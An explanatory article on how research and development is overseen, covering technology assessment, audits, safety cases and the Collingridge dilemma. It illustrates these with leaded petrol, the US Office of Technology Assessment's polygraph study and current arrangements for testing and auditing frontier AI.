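# Technology assessment and the oversight of research and development: testing, compliance and review

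## What it means to oversee research and development

Oversight of research and development means that people other than those building a new technology examine it and sometimes restrain it. Examples include a hospital ethics committee reviewing the plan of a drug trial, an aviation authority certifying an airliner, and a parliamentary office publishing a study of gene editing. The committee and the authority can refuse approval, while the parliamentary office can only advise. Most countries have several such arrangements, each of which developed in response to a particular kind of hazard and has its own vocabulary.

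### The problem

The people who build a technology usually know the most about it and gain from its release, while others bear much of the risk. For example, a drug company has both the trial data and the sales forecast for a drug, but the patients who take it see neither.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the same arrangement among frontier developers, the companies that train AI systems at or near the highest level of capability. These companies compete on capability, speed and market position while also judging whether their own systems are too risky to release. The paper calls this a structural conflict of interest and points to pressure on safety staff to narrow their tests or sign off early. Outside assessors don't have that conflict, but they often lack the access they need to judge the risk. Much of oversight is an attempt to give them that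 access, either by making the developer hand over evidence or by sending somebody in to look.

Even honest developers need scrutiny, because close-knit teams tend to stop voicing doubts and a company may not foresee what strangers will do with its product. Expertise also cannot settle how much risk other people should have to run. Developers told a British parliamentary inquiry that they would not release unsafe models. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the inquiry heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. The resulting report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), concludes that decisions about acceptable risk must rest with a government accountable to Parliament. This conclusion is about who has the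 authority to decide, so it would hold even if every company were candid and well informed.

Oversight has drawbacks. Microsoft gathered experts from eight fields, including civil aviation, pharmaceuticals and nuclear energy, and reported in *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* that every testing regime trades safety against aims such as efficiency and innovation. Strict testing before release gives strong assurance, but it uses more resources and adapts slowly. Microsoft develops AI and has an interest in lighter rules, but the trade-off is real, because delaying a good drug by a year also harms patients.

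### When oversight can act

Before research begins, a funder or committee has only a plan to review. It can refuse the plan or ask for a safer design, and it has to rely on argument and on experience with similar work. Once development is under way, overseers can inspect and test what has been made. The work itself may now be dangerous, as when a laboratory grows a pathogen or a pilot flies a prototype, so they care about containment as well as the eventual product.

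Releasing a product affects people who had no part in the project. The law on medicines and aircraft puts its main barrier at this point. After release, evidence comes from the product's use, and the remedies are repair, restriction and recall.

Fields differ in how they test and how they use the results. Microsoft contrasts the strict testing before release in aviation, medical devices, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals with testing in cybersecurity and the stress testing of banks. In those last two fields, the systems being tested keep interacting with a changing environment, and testers may use the results more to learn about risk than to trigger enforcement.

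The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found gaps in Britain's oversight of AI at nearly every stage. It listed weak controls on training and internal use, no requirement to prove safety before release, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt deployment.

### The mechanisms

*Technology assessment* is the organised study of a technology's likely effects, done to advise the people who make decisions about it. Early American assessments, in the 1960s, covered subjects such as supersonic transport and genetic screening. An assessment office can publish and argue for its findings, but it has no power to stop the technologies it assesses.

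In *research review*, a committee examines a proposed study before it begins and can refuse it or demand changes. The committee judges the experiment, including the danger to volunteers, laboratory staff or the public, but not any product that may follow years later.

*Approval before release* is a rule that nobody may sell or use a product until an authority has judged the evidence and given permission.

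*Conformity assessment* is a check that a product or process meets stated requirements. Sometimes the maker does the check and signs a declaration, and sometimes an outside body does it. In either case, the checker need not judge whether the requirements are good.

In an *independent audit*, an outside party with access to non-public information verifies a developer's claims and practices. This access distinguishes an audit from a review of published documents. An auditor may read internal records, interview staff and repeat the developer's measurements.

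A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer normally writes it, and someone else has to decide whether it is good enough. The argument breaks one overall claim into smaller claims, each with its own support, so that a critic can challenge any single step.

*Monitoring after release* means collecting reports and data on a product in use. It must include a way to correct, restrict or withdraw the product, because otherwise it is only record-keeping.

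Nearly all of these mechanisms use evidence from tests. In AI, a test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do is usually called an *evaluation*. An evaluator might test whether a model can find flaws in software, observe how it behaves on ordinary tasks, or try to get past its safeguards with persuasive prompts.

The *burden of proof* determines whether the developer must show that a product is safe or the authority must show that it is dangerous. It matters most when there is little evidence, because a product whose safety is uncertain stays out of use if the developer carries the burden and stays on sale if the authority does.

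The table gives the usual form of each mechanism. Particular laws depart from it.

| Mechanism | When it acts | Question it answers | Who decides | Who carries the burden of proof | Can it stop the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology assessment | Before or alongside development | What effects is this technology likely to have, and on whom? | The legislature or ministers who receive the advice | Neither side; the assessors gather evidence | No |
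| Research review | Before a study begins | Are the risks of this study justified and under control? | A review committee | The researcher | Yes, the study cannot start |
| Evaluation | During development, before release and in use | What can the system do, or be made to do? | Whoever receives the result, often the developer | Depends on the rule that uses the result | Not by itself |
| Approval before release | Between development and sale | Is the evidence good enough for this use? | A public authority | The developer | Yes, it blocks sale or use |
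| Conformity assessment | Usually before release, sometimes repeated | Does the product or process meet the stated requirements? | The maker or an outside body | The maker | Only where law or contract demands conformity |
| Independent audit | At intervals, or after a major change | Are the developer's claims true, and does it follow its standards? | The auditor gives a finding; others act on it | The developer supports its claims; the auditor checks them | Not by itself |
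| Safety case | Before a risky step, with later revisions | Why is this system acceptably safe for this use? | A regulator, or the company's own management | The developer | Only if permission depends on its acceptance |
| Monitoring after release | In use | Is the product causing harm? | The developer or an authority | Often the authority, though makers may have to report harm | Yes, by restriction or recall, after exposure has begun |

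### Terms that are easy to confuse

The word "assessment" is confusing because it covers several different activities. A technology assessment produces a report but, unlike an approval, does not grant permission, so a legislature that commissions one has not yet controlled anything. A conformity assessment may determine whether a product can be sold. Brundage and colleagues use the word more broadly still, for any activity that measures a system or its developer, or checks a claim about them. What an assessment can do depends on the law or contract behind it.

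A test measures a thing, while an audit examines the people and records behind a claim. The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, describes how the American road safety agency tests cars by crashing them into walls with dummies inside, then publishes the data. An auditor at the car factory would check whether the tested car matched the cars on sale, and whether the company had left any bad runs out of its report. Brundage and colleagues find that outsiders have the same trouble with AI, because public information rarely shows the exact conditions of an evaluation, or whether a company softened or withheld a poor result. Further tests of the public product would not reveal this. However, an audit can confirm that a company carried out a test faithfully even when the test itself was bad.

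Complying with a rule does not guarantee safety, because the rule covers only what its writers foresaw. A product can meet every requirement and still injure someone, and breaking a paperwork rule may harm no one. Compliance is therefore evidence of safety only to the extent that the rule addresses the hazard. For AI, the rules themselves are unsettled. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed missing definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds first among the gaps it identified. The experts whom Microsoft consulted on genome editing and nanoscience had found thresholds hard to set before the particular use is known, and general-purpose AI raises the same difficulty. A company's compliance with its own safety policy does not show that the policy is strict enough.

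Binding review differs from advisory review in what happens after a disagreement. A binding reviewer can refuse, and the law enforces the refusal. An advisory reviewer has to persuade. The two government bodies that test frontier AI are advisory in this sense:

- CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is an office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that evaluates frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers.
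- AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, is a research organisation inside the British government that tests leading AI systems before and after release and informs ministers about their risks.

The Associated Press reported that by November 2026 the American office had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The office's earlier agreements and evaluations carry the name CAISI.

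Advice can influence what developers do. Brundage and colleagues credit both bodies with finding safety problems that developers then addressed before release, though the developers did so voluntarily. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that a company that cooperates only by choice may still keep a new model from testers until launch, stay silent about an incident, or do nothing when the public body disagrees with it. It proposes that AISI continue to supply technical evidence while a separate new regulator holds the legal powers. According to the Society for Computers & Law summary, these would include the power to pause high-risk training and to prohibit deployment.

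### The AI terms

An AI *model* is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of numbers, its *weights*, and only in small part from instructions a programmer wrote. A *training run* is the long computation that sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them using data. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Customers normally use a larger *system*, in which the developer adds other software to the model, such as filters and web search tools, so two systems built on the same model can carry quite different risks.

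*Internal deployment* is the use of a model by its own developer, often before any public release. Staff may have it write the company's software or help with research on the next model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that this use affects which products later reach the public and how soon. The paper also finds that current rules blur the line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment", so a system in daily use inside a company may escape obligations altogether. The size of the problem is hard to judge. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, acknowledges a significant lack of information about how companies deploy AI internally and treats that lack as a governance problem in itself. Outside testers can examine some of these models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had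 done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased.

Developers release models in two main ways. In *release through a service*, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls, and customers send requests to them. The developer can watch for misuse, alter the model or switch it off. In *release of weights*, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can copy, modify and run them, with or without the original safeguards. Once people have copied a model widely, no one can reliably recall it. Monitoring may still reveal harm from the model, but few ways to correct it remain.

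### Products that keep changing

A drug or an aircraft type has a fixed specification when the authority approves it, and the manufacturer must go back to the authority to make any significant change to the formula or the wing. An AI service can change from week to week under the same name, and the company may have used the underlying model internally before any customer had access to it.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or its surrounding software and users find new uses for it. They propose that every finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions no longer hold. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as company governance periodically, conduct a new review after a new release or a serious incident, and use automated checks for the parts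 that change fastest. This scheme gives release much less weight than drug and aircraft law does, because important uses of an AI model can begin before release and its developer can keep changing it afterwards.

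## The choice between early and late control

An overseer who acts before a technology is in use has little evidence about its effects. By the time that evidence is available, users may depend on the technology and companies may have invested heavily in it. David Collingridge, a researcher at Aston University in England, made a general argument about this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Writers on technology policy call the problem the Collingridge dilemma.

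### The dilemma

The argument has four steps:

1. While a technology is new, changing it is easy, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify control.
2. The effects become visible only when the technology is in wide use.
3. By then it is entrenched. People, businesses and other technologies have adjusted to it, so changing it is expensive and slow.
4. Control therefore comes either blind or too late.

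The last step is stronger than Collingridge's own wording. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes a passage from the book in which he calls late control "costly and slow", so it may still be worth having. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) also notes that he is vague about what counts as "early" and "late". A technology may be entrenched in one use and still easy to change in another.

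### How a technology becomes entrenched

A technology gets harder to change as people sink money into it, users come to depend on it, and organised interests form around it. Collingridge's book describes such a process in electricity supply, which he called the "hedging circle". In Genus and Stirling's account, planners assume that demand will grow strongly because they regard a shortage as the worst possible mistake. They expand a system of large central power stations to meet the forecast. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, for instance by installing electric heating, so demand grows as predicted and gives the planners a reason to build more.

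After several rounds of building, the power stations are a large investment that nobody can recover, and households own equipment that needs their output. Much of the expert advice comes from people working for the large organisations and governments that favour the existing system. Advisers and planners can all act in good faith and still see local generation or energy efficiency as riskier, because the planners count only a failure to meet the forecast as an error.

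### Whether anyone can foresee the effects

New technologies often do harm in familiar ways. Edward Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks*, which reviews some forty years of experience with environmental and safety risks, finds that most of the major successes in controlling them involved familiar harms. Regulators can measure the smoke, waste and energy use of a new industrial process, and know their effects, even though they may not understand the process itself.

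Foresight is much harder in three situations that Parson identifies:

- The way the harm occurs is itself a new discovery. Chemists found only in the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons, then in wide use, destroy the ozone layer.
- The harm depends mainly on how people respond, as with smartphones and dangerous driving.
- The technology is a loose collection of capabilities under one name. Parson's examples include artificial intelligence and nanotechnology.

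Sometimes people foresee the harm and society goes ahead anyway. Engineers first tried lead as a petrol additive in 1921, to stop engines from "knocking". The European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* recounts that Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned at the time that lead poisoning would spread so gradually that people would not notice it. *Ethyl lead gas history* reports that other additives were available, but that researchers at General Motors expected to make more money from lead.

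Robert Kehoe's work dominated the evidence for decades afterwards. He had studied workers in the lead industry and concluded that harm began above 80 micrograms of lead per 100 millilitres of blood. City dwellers in Britain typically had 10 to 25, so they appeared safe. By the time McEvoy wrote *An Analysis of Some Control Strategies for Environmental Lead* (1979), a thesis that Collingridge supervised, several studies suggested that much lower levels could damage children's development, though none was conclusive. Genus and Stirling describe Kehoe's threshold as erroneous. The early warning existed in this case, but it did not persuade the people who could have acted on it.

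### Whether late control can work

Leaded petrol also shows that governments can control an entrenched product. In 1979 Herbert Needleman began publishing a study of lead in the milk teeth of thousands of American children. Mike Sutton relates in a history for *Chemistry World* that the more exposed children had IQ scores four points lower on average, and that the lead industry's association responded by asking Congress to drop or delay its plans for controls. Fuel companies also fought hard to keep the additive. However, *Chemistry World*'s *The rise and fall of leaded petrol* explains that lead disabled the catalytic converters that cleaned other pollutants from car exhaust, which gave regulators a separate reason to remove it.

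The United States eventually phased lead out of gasoline. Newell and Kerr (2003), in *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption*, followed American refineries from 1971 to 1995 and found evidence that tradable permits made the change more efficient. Under this system, a refinery that can cut lead cheaply sells its spare allowance to one that cannot. Late control worked, but it came half a century after Henderson's warning, and any damage to children exposed before then may be permanent.

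Cars followed a similar course. Millions of polluting cars were on the road before regulators began to clean them up, and Parson counts this as a success only if the environment can tolerate the delay. In civil aviation and nuclear power, by contrast, operators built precautions into the equipment and daily routines. Entrenchment helps safety here, because the precautions are as hard to remove as the machines. These industries have relatively few sites or use standard designs, and they have skilled operators and little political opposition to strict control. Parson acknowledges that a few decades with few deaths may be too short to judge the risk of rare disasters.

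### Collingridge's remedy

Collingridge assumed that decisions about technology will often be wrong, so he advised choosing those whose errors people can find quickly and correct cheaply. Genus and Stirling set out his terms. A decision is *corrigible* if its mistakes are easy to correct, and its *control cost* is the cost of correcting them. A technology is *insensitive to error* if a wrong choice makes little difference to the final result. When the control cost is unknown, he preferred options with low fixed costs because less money is at stake.

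David Collingridge favoured technologies that can still be corrected once problems appear. For electricity, this favours many small generating units over a few giant ones, although small units give up economies of scale. His warning signs of inflexibility were long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and he applied them to nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. By the same test, an AI model offered through a service is easier to correct than one whose weights have been published.

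Later writers often cite Collingridge's dilemma but neglect his remedy. Genus and Stirling find that work on responsible innovation, a movement to build foresight and public consultation into research, tends to reduce his advice to watching for errors and fixing them. It gives less attention to his other proposals, such as keeping several technologies available and exposing experts to criticism. Collingridge also saw that competition can narrow the options, because rivals race to improve one design and stop exploring others. Genus and Stirling draw on his work to propose a way to hold innovators to account for features that people can check now, such as openness and reversibility, even when nobody can predict the outcome.

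The remedy has limits. Collingridge does not explain how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people would gain influence. Small steps also fit badly with a problem such as climate change, which may need fast, large ones. Liebert and Schmidt add that his criteria, applied strictly, could stop all development of new technologies. The remedy also still requires foresight. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) argues that anyone who wants to avoid losing control later has to deal with uncertainty about the effects early on.

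Correction also needs an institution that can order it. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of public control over AI, lists what this involves: a way to record evidence, access to a responsible authority, a reasoned response that others can review, and practical power to carry it out.

### A worked illustration

A simple sum shows how the costs of early and late control affect the choice. The numbers here are invented.

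Suppose that early control costs *c*, whether or not the technology turns out to be harmful. If the authority waits and the technology is harmless, it pays nothing. If the technology is harmful, society suffers harm *H* before control takes effect and then pays *C* for late control. With a probability *p* of harm, the expected cost of waiting is *p* × (*C* + *H*). Acting early is cheaper when

*p* > *c* / (*C* + *H*).

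Suppose early control costs 10 and late control, needed only if the technology proves harmful, costs 100. If late control comes in time to prevent any harm, acting early has the lower expected cost when the chance that the technology is harmful is above 10%. If the technology does harm costing 100 before late control takes effect, the threshold falls to 5%.

The 5% threshold assumes that early control is certain to prevent the harm. If it has only an even chance, because nobody yet knows what to control, the threshold doubles to 10%. The calculation also omits several other considerations.

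**Learning while waiting.** Suppose the authority can watch a small trial for a year, find out for certain whether the product is harmful, and still control it at a cost of 20, with no harm in the meantime. Waiting then has an expected cost of 20 × *p*, where *p* is the chance that the product is harmful, so paying 10 to control it immediately makes sense only if *p* exceeds 50%. A corrigible technology makes this kind of waiting possible.

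**Irreversible harm.** Late control cannot repair permanent damage, so *H* has to include all the losses that follow. If *H* is 900, the threshold is 1%, and a large enough *H* would justify action on almost any suspicion. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control of frontier AI, argues that control over an irreversible decision exists only if someone can prevent or limit it beforehand. Early control can also do lasting damage, for example if a research team breaks up and never re-forms.

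Collingridge distrusted methods that turn ignorance into a single probability. McEvoy faced this problem with lead, since nobody could value the benefit of removing it. He therefore compared ways of reducing exposure by their cost per unit of lead removed from the blood. A government could buy a cheap one as insurance or decide that it cost too much, but the comparison could not show whether the insurance was worth buying. The 5% threshold can help because an official who cannot estimate the chance of harm may still be able to judge whether it is plausibly below 5%.

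### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle supports early action under uncertainty. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, they should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay cost-effective measures.

The case for early control rests on how an innovation's benefits and harms are distributed. Parson observes that the benefits are usually immediate and go to identifiable people, while the harms tend to be delayed and spread across the public. The people who gain can lobby at once, when those who will be harmed may not yet know it. Requiring proof of harm before regulating therefore favours the developer, as it did with leaded petrol.

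Critics object that almost any new technology might cause serious harm, so requiring proof of safety would stop them all, including those that replace something worse. Parson gives figures for electricity as an example. Pollution from American coal-fired power stations caused an estimated 13,200 deaths in 2010. The Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986 killed about 35 people soon afterwards and was projected to cause about 4,000 later deaths from cancer. A country that rejects reactors out of caution and burns coal instead may lose more lives.

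Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that the Rio Declaration's wording requires a serious threat and a measure whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks, including the harm from whatever people use instead. It does not demand proof of safety. This is a good answer, but it makes the principle less decisive, because the parties still have to argue about how likely and how large the harm is.

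### Innovation without prior permission

The rival view is that people should be free to build and sell new things by default, while the law deals with harms as they appear. Regulators know least at the beginning, so their early rules are the most likely to be wrong. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, warn that detailed rules may fix early assumptions in law. They also cite the economist George Stigler's argument that regulated companies have more influence over rules than scattered consumers do, so an early rule may protect established firms. The losses from such rules are hard to see because they include products that were never made.

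Advocates of late control cite the American policies of the 1990s that shielded the internet from regulation. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan takes a similar position, warning against "smothering" AI in bureaucracy at an early stage. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) quote this warning and disagree with it in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*.

The main objection to this approach is that it depends on correcting mistakes later, when entrenchment makes correction hard. Supporters of precaution point to social media, and link two decades of light regulation to damage to mental health and democracy. Defenders can reply that the causes of those problems are disputed, that laws on fraud and negligence apply from the first day, and that America did eventually remove lead from petrol. This reply is convincing for harms that appear quickly and that money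 can compensate, but weak for harms that are slow or permanent, and lead poisoning in children can be both. The internet does not settle the argument, because both sides cite the results of much the same hands-off policy.

### The pacing problem

The "pacing problem" is the claim that law moves more slowly than technology. In *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (Technology Liberation Front, 2018), Adam Thierer attributes it partly to citizens who quickly adopt new tools and expect better ones, and partly to governments that have become less able to adapt. He regards Collingridge's dilemma as largely a restatement of the same problem, but they differ. Passing laws overnight would solve the pacing problem, but legislators still would not know what to write while a technology's effects were unknown.

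The newness of a technology only partly explains delays in regulating it. Parson finds that when the type of harm is familiar, regulation usually lags and then catches up. The discovery of a new type of harm predicts delay better, because scientists need time to agree and the affected industries have time to organise.

The facts about AI can change quickly, as test scores show. The ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes reasoning tests for AI, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that humans could solve every environment in its new test, while frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for the company's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). An inquiry that began in March on the assumption that models could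 not do such tasks would have been out of date within eight months. However, the scores measure only ability, not how much harm a model causes or how entrenched it is.

One response is to act early with rules that are easy to change. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes this as one way out of the dilemma, along with early study of the futures a technology might bring. Eguiluz and colleagues see the European Union's AI Act as an example. It provides for "regulatory sandboxes" where companies test systems under official supervision before sale, and authorities can suspend a test that reveals serious risks. Parson would go further and give bodies with technical expertise more power to tighten or loosen controls as evidence arrives, including some power to decide which technologies the rules cover. He accepts that this would move authority away from elected legislatures, and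 that affected companies would need a way to challenge the decisions.

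## Technology assessment: studying effects in advance

Technology assessment is meant to address Collingridge's dilemma by giving decision-makers more information about a technology while it is still easy to change. The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress*, a history of scientific advice to American legislators, traces the term to 1966 and the circle of Emilio Daddario, a congressman who chaired a science subcommittee. Congress was soon arguing over missile defence, supersonic aircraft and the space programme, and much of its technical advice came from the executive agencies that wanted the funding. Daddario proposed an agency that would work only for Congress.

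### The Office of Technology Assessment

The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Its basic function, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, was to provide "early indications" of the probable good and bad effects of applying a technology. Twelve members of Congress governed the office, three from each party in each chamber, and the chair alternated between the House and the Senate. The director sat with them but had no vote.

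A typical study went through five steps:

1. A committee chairman requested it, with the consent of the committee's senior member from the other party. The board could also request studies.
2. The board approved or refused the request.
3. A small team of staff gathered the existing evidence, with help from contractors and an advisory panel that included people with opposing interests.
4. Outside experts and affected groups criticised the work.
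5. OTA delivered the report to the committee and usually published it. The report set out several policy options and recommended none of them.

The office employed up to about 200 people and consulted perhaps 2,000 outside experts a year. A full report usually took 18 to 24 months and cost about half a million dollars. By 1995 OTA had produced about 750 publications, including background papers and workshop proceedings, on subjects from nuclear proliferation to hip fractures.

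The board of the Office of Technology Assessment was split evenly between the parties, but this did not at first prevent political interference. Board members placed their own aides on the office's staff, and in 1977 a Republican resigned from the board, complaining that its chairman, Senator Edward Kennedy, had made it a "one-man operation". The next director, Russell Peterson, took control of hiring, although a senator threatened to halve his budget for doing so.

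### One study, from request to law

A polygraph, or lie detector, records a person's breathing, circulation and sweating during questioning, and an examiner infers from the readings whether the person is lying. In 1983 the Reagan administration moved to test many more federal employees, to screen people with access to secrets and to trace leaks. On 3 February that year, the Democratic chairman and the senior Republican of the House Committee on Government Operations asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to review the scientific evidence on polygraph testing.

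OTA chose Leonard Saxe of Boston University as principal investigator. Its twelve-member advisory panel included the president of a polygraph firm, a trade union official and psychologists from both sides of the dispute. The CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency were among the agencies that supplied information or commented on drafts. The team re-examined earlier studies of real cases and laboratory simulations rather than running new experiments, and surveyed federal agencies about their use of the polygraph.

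The Office of Technology Assessment's *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983) appeared in November, nine months after the request. It covers only scientific validity, as the House Committee on Government Operations had asked, and leaves out privacy and constitutional rights. The team found meaningful evidence for the polygraph only in investigations of specific crimes, where results varied widely. It found only four relevant studies of screening, all seriously flawed, and concluded that they did not establish the test's validity. The committee criticized the plans in the title of its own report, *The Administration's Initiatives to Expand Polygraph Use and Impose Lifelong Censorship* (1983), issued on 22 November.

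The clearest effect came five years later and concerned private employers, who gave 90% of the two million polygraph tests in 1987, according to an OTA estimate reported in the Los Angeles Times' *House OKs Limits on Lie Detector Tests*. *Polygraph Protection Act of 1987* (1988), the Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources' report on its bill, quotes OTA on the lack of evidence for screening. It also calculates that a test with 95% accuracy would label 47 innocent people guilty in every 1,000 tested. This figure fits a group of 1,000 with 50 liars. The test would wrongly flag 5% of the 950 honest people, or about 47, and correctly flag about 47 of the liars, so someone who fails is as likely to be honest as not.

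Like OTA's findings, the Senate bill distinguished between screening tests, which it banned, and tests used to investigate a specific loss, which it allowed under restrictions. The *Employee Polygraph Protection Act* became law in June 1988, and Cross (1989) estimated that it eliminated 85% of the tests then in use.

OTA deserves only some of the credit, because House committees had already found the evidence inadequate in 1965 and 1976, and members of Congress had introduced almost 50 bills on private polygraph testing since the early 1970s. The findings were also presented less cautiously in debate. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes Ban on Polygraph Tests for Job Applicants*, Kennedy cited a recent OTA study as showing that examiners were wrong 25% of the time. In its 1983 study, OTA had declined to give any overall figure for accuracy.

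The Act also exempted government employers, although the original request had been about federal staff. Federal screening continued for decades. The National Academy of Sciences questioned its validity again in 2002. The Congressional Research Service (2007) reports that the Department of Energy did not stop screening employees without a specific cause until October 2006.

### Why Congress closed the office

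In 1994 Republicans won control of Congress for the first time in four decades, after promising to cut Congress's own spending. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) cost about $20 million a year, or 1% of that budget. Closing it saved little, but showed that the new majority was willing to cut an agency that served Congress. OTA had few defenders because it worked mainly for committee chairmen, and many new members hardly knew it existed. Proposals to move it into another agency failed, and it closed on 29 September 1995. Congress never repealed the 1972 Act that created OTA, so it could revive the office by funding it and appointing a new board.

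Critics made three main charges.

Robert Walker, who chaired the House Science Committee, complained that reports from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) often arrived after Congress had decided. Former staff replied that they mostly studied slow problems, which one of them compared to termites in the basement rather than a wolf at the door. Many of these problems did come back to Congress year after year. But a committee that has to vote next month can't wait for a long study, and the polygraph study shows that OTA could finish a narrow review in nine months.

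Ron Packard, who managed the bill that ended funding for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), argued that it duplicated work other congressional agencies could do. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, were another candidate. But The New Atlantis points out that their committees usually have to agree on a recommendation, and sometimes leave out people with conflicting views to get one. OTA sought out those people and left the choice to Congress. The later output of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, also counts against the charge of duplication. GAO published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and April 2020, while OTA in its maturity had published 20 to 30 reports a year.

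**Bias.** In 1984 a physicist under contract to the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) wrote a background paper on President Reagan's missile defense plan. He judged the plan's chance of success too remote to be a basis for national policy. The paper went beyond setting out options, and it had not gone through an advisory panel, OTA's usual safeguard. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of trying to discredit the plan, though it praised the office's quality controls in general. Later OTA reports used a fuller process and still reached pessimistic conclusions.

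The charge of bias is fair when applied to the 1984 paper but harder to support against OTA as a whole, because its reports on deregulation annoyed Democrats too. Still, Democrats had dominated Congress throughout OTA's existence, and many Republicans remained unconvinced that the office served both parties equally, even though its board was evenly split between them.

### What GAO does instead

GAO began with a pilot study of biometric technology for border control, such as fingerprint scanners. It consulted 35 outside experts, convened with help from the National Academies, and published the results in November 2002. In 2019 it set up a larger office for science and technology, which it planned to expand from 49 staff to as many as 140. That office also audits federal science programmes, writes guides to estimating the cost of technical projects and gives committees technical help.

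GAO has no specific statutory mandate for technology assessment and relies on instructions that accompany its yearly budget. It mainly reviews how agencies have spent money and run programmes, which gives it practice in checking evidence but less in studying effects that have not happened yet. The National Academy of Public Administration, which reviewed the arrangements for Congress in 2019, recommended strengthening GAO. It did not evaluate a revival of OTA because, one of its panel members explained, Congress had declined to revive the office for 25 years.

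### Later forms of assessment

People who wanted more technology assessment also criticised OTA's methods. Richard Sclove, in a Wilson Center report summarised by the Congressional Research Service, argued that OTA's appearance of objectivity hid value judgments about what to study and which effects mattered, and that it had no way to develop and use the informed views of ordinary people. Former staff answered that affected groups had taken part in every study, but these were mostly organised groups with an existing stake.

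European parliaments began setting up their own technology assessment offices in the 1980s. In France, members of parliament write the reports themselves, with expert help. The German Bundestag contracts the work to a research institute. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology is best known for briefings of about four pages, which suit busy legislators but leave less room for original analysis.

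Denmark gave the task partly to the public. In a *consensus conference*, about 15 citizens with no special knowledge of the subject spend two weekends learning about it and choosing questions. They then question experts in public and write a report that all of them can accept. After the first conference, on gene technology in 1987, the Danish parliament excluded animal gene technology from a state research programme. The conferences show what informed citizens think, although the panels are too small to be statistically representative of the country. The Danish Board of Technology, which ran them, later lost its state funding, like OTA, but continued as a private foundation.

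*Constructive technology assessment*, which Dutch researchers developed in the 1980s, brings users and critics together with engineers while a design can still be changed. It aims to improve the design, so it can succeed even if no legislator reads a report. It needs a developer willing to listen, and it can favour participants who accept that the technology should exist.

In *real-time technology assessment*, social scientists work alongside a research programme for years. They follow the research and public attitudes to it, and report back while the scientists are still choosing what to do next. David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz proposed the approach in 2002, and Arizona State University applied it to nanotechnology. *Anticipatory governance* extends the idea from one programme to society at large. Like real-time technology assessment, it does not depend on a single correct forecast. It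 aims to build a lasting ability to imagine several possible futures, involve the public and bring the resulting lessons into laboratories and policy.

*Responsible innovation* turns these ideas into demands on researchers and the bodies that fund them. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten set out four in 2013:

- Anticipation means asking what might follow from the work, including effects that nobody intends.
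- Reflection means examining one's own purposes and assumptions.
- Inclusion means hearing from people outside the project.
- Responsiveness means being ready to change the work as a result.

Researchers on a British project on cooling the climate planned to pump water through a hose to a balloon one kilometre up, to test equipment that might one day spread reflective particles much higher. In 2011 their funder made the trial conditional on review by an independent panel. The panel was broadly satisfied on safety and legal compliance but wanted more work on communication, future uses and the views of the public. The review had force because the funder controlled the money, and the funder postponed the trial. The team cancelled it in 2012, citing the lack of rules for such research and a patent application that raised concerns about conflicts of interest. A conventional safety review would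 probably have let the trial proceed, because the water itself posed little danger.

### Whether assessments predict well

There is little evidence on how accurate technology assessments are, because few people have systematically compared them with what later happened. Judgments of the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) come mostly from legislators, former staff and think tanks. Peter Drucker, a writer on management, predicted that the office would be a "fiasco" because nobody can know the long-term effects of a new technology. OTA largely avoided this problem because Congress kept it to practical questions and it rarely speculated about the distant future.

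Individual cases can mislead. A 1937 government report on technological trends singled out air conditioning, plastics and television for study, which looks perceptive now, but a few successes mean little without a count of the failures. The polygraph study held up well when the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the subject in 2002, but the study had judged existing evidence about an existing device, which is easier than forecasting.

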